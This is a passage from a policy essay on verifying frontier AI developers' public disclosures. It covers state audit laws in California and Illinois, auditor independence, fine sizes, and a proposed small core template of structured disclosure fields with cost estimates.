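California's law, SB 53, provides for little of this checking. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group opposed making SB 53 the national standard, so it had reason to stress the gaps, but nothing in the law's text contradicts this criticism.

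Illinois added an audit requirement, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer must then publish the audit report, with redactions where necessary.

The auditor mainly reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which is a narrower question than whether its test results are right. But the same section of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor arguably has to check whether those statements are true. A template would make this much easier, because the auditor could pick 20 claims at random from a list of fields and follow the evidence links to their sources, instead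 of first having to work out what the company has claimed from 200 pages of prose.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The law bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also predicts a shortage of qualified auditors, because traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

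The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how few people know enough to audit AI developers. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Rules against conflicts of interest could exclude a large share of qualified auditors, though these moves are no reason to distrust the contributors' work. Two recent California laws may help, one on organisations that verify AI systems and the other on a public register of AI auditors.

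Penalties matter most for statements that nobody can easily check. The states' maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's fines over training-data summaries can reach 3% of turnover. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, but a public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk might.

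The state bans on false statements are also narrow, covering only catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with the company's own framework. They exempt statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. An inflated score on a coding test would probably fall outside these bans, though ordinary laws against misleading customers or investors might apply. If a template became compulsory, the bans should cover every field in it.

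US auditors check a company's accounts, but the SEC doesn't require them to check the XBRL tags. A figure can therefore be right in the accounts and wrong in the database that investors download. AI regulators should make sure audits cover the structured record as well as the system card.

### A small core or the full form?

A small compulsory core with strict checks looks like the better way to begin. A full template would be more useful to readers than a short one if developers filled it in properly, but it could be long. Yang and colleagues drew 217 fields from open-source projects. Nobody enforced the rules at BioSample, and its experience suggests that a long form with weak checks would mostly collect bad answers.

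| Core field | Closest existing requirement |
|---|---|
| Model and configuration, each with an identifier | EU form, for the model |
| Release date | EU form and state laws |
| Inputs and outputs | EU form; outputs only in California and Illinois |
| Intended uses, and restrictions on use | California and Illinois |
| Training compute, as a range, with stages included | EU form, in confidence |
| Main sources of training data | EU public summary |
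| Conditions of each advertised test score | None |
| Risk level, policy version and condition met | State laws, as a prose summary |
| Who checked each safety claim | State laws, as a prose summary |
| Reason for any missing answer | State laws, for redactions |

Developers already have to write down most of the core for somebody. The exception is the row on test scores, which buyers would probably use most. It should apply to every score a company uses to advertise a model, so a developer that didn't want to explain a result could leave it out of the announcement.

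Partnership on AI's 2026 draft recommendations take a different approach to choosing what to disclose. Two people who work with the organisation describe them in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026). They help companies find "material" information about AI for their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. The recommendations concern the whole company more than any one model, and would help an investor who wants to know who on the board is responsible for AI risk.

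Allison-Hope and Wallace draw on decades of work in sustainability reporting, and they are right that no single report can serve investors, researchers and governments equally well. A structured record helps because software can show each group a different selection of fields. Materiality is a weaker guide for choosing the core fields, because each company would judge for itself what matters to readers, and two companies could reasonably publish different facts. Allison-Hope and Wallace also call for standard topics and formats, which would do more for comparability.

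The cost of a core is hard to estimate because no frontier developer has published one. XBRL gives a rough idea of the clerical cost. A survey by the American Institute of CPAs found that small listed companies paid outside firms about $10,000 a year for tagging in 2014, and about $5,500 a few years later. Those fees covered tagging the accounts, not preparing them. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks that developers ready for the California and New York laws will need only modest changes to meet most of the Illinois requirements, which suggests that the companies already have much of the information.

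Suppose each answer takes an hour to write and another hour to check. A core of 30 answers would take 60 hours per release, and 217 would take 434. Both are small compared with the work of producing a 200-page system card, but a few answers would take much longer than average. Lawyers might spend a week on the sources of training data and two minutes on the release date. Test scores also add work, since a card with 80 scores needs 80 sets of test conditions. Software should fill those in from the test logs.

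Companies may treat a small core as the most they need to say. Developers should therefore have to keep publishing their full cards, and the editors should be able to move a field into the core once several companies have shown that they can answer it. Regulators could also be lenient at first. The SEC limited companies' liability for honest mistakes during their first two years of tagging, and a similar period would give AI developers time to learn the form without excusing false answers.
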